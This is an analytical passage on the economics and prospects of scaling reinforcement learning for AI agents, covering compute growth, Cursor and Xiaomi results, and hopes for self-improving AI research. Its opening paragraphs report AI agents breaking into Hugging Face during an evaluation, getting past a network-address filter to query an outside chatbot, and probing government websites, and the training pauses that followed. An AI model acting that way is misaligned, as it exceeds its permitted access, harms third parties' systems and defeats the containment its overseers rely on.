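None of the 2025 forecasts allowed for companies stopping RL runs that had become dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on RL training intended for deployment and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

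A more serious pause followed in September, after an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

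A two-week pause has little direct effect. A company whose RL compute grows fourfold a year would lose two weeks of growth, or about 5%. The safeguards may have a more lasting effect. Pretraining only involves predicting text, but RL for agents lets a model act millions of times with real tools and rewards it for getting results. More capable models need better containment. Network restrictions and monitoring make each environment more expensive, and some realistic tasks may be too risky to train on at all. It is unclear how much this will slow RL, because that depends on how often the incidents recur.

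### What proponents expect now

People who are scaling RL remain confident. Cursor concluded from Composer 1.5's results on the company's own benchmark that "RL for coding can be continually scaled with predictable intelligence improvements". In May 2026 it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and expected "a major leap in model capability". Cursor had already raised RL compute above pretraining compute, so its decision to pay for both is consistent with there being less room to scale RL alone after parity.

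Xiaomi's results are easier to examine. During RL, its larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and its smaller model's from 48.7% to 65.7%. *MiMo-V2.6* presents this as a step towards models that improve themselves. A gain of 14 points for $2.6 million is cheap, and if RL did cost about a fifth as much as pretraining, Xiaomi could spend five times as much on RL before it matched the cost of pretraining. But the curve may flatten, so the extra spending might not add another 14 points.

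One commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last one, because models would learn to complete longer tasks that are worth more to customers. Ord agreed that RL would let models think for longer but doubted that many people would pay for it. At today's prices, a subscriber who spends about $1 a day would have to spend about $1,000 a day for a thousandfold increase in inference-time compute. He was less sure about businesses and thought coding might be an exception.

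The most ambitious hope is that AI will do the research itself. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and Anthropic projects that in 2027 its models will make breakthroughs that would otherwise take years. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same essay called for companies to coordinate on slowing down. If he is right, better methods could keep raising the return on RL after its compute can no longer grow quickly. Ord's estimates assume the methods of 2024 and 2025, so they can't rule this out.
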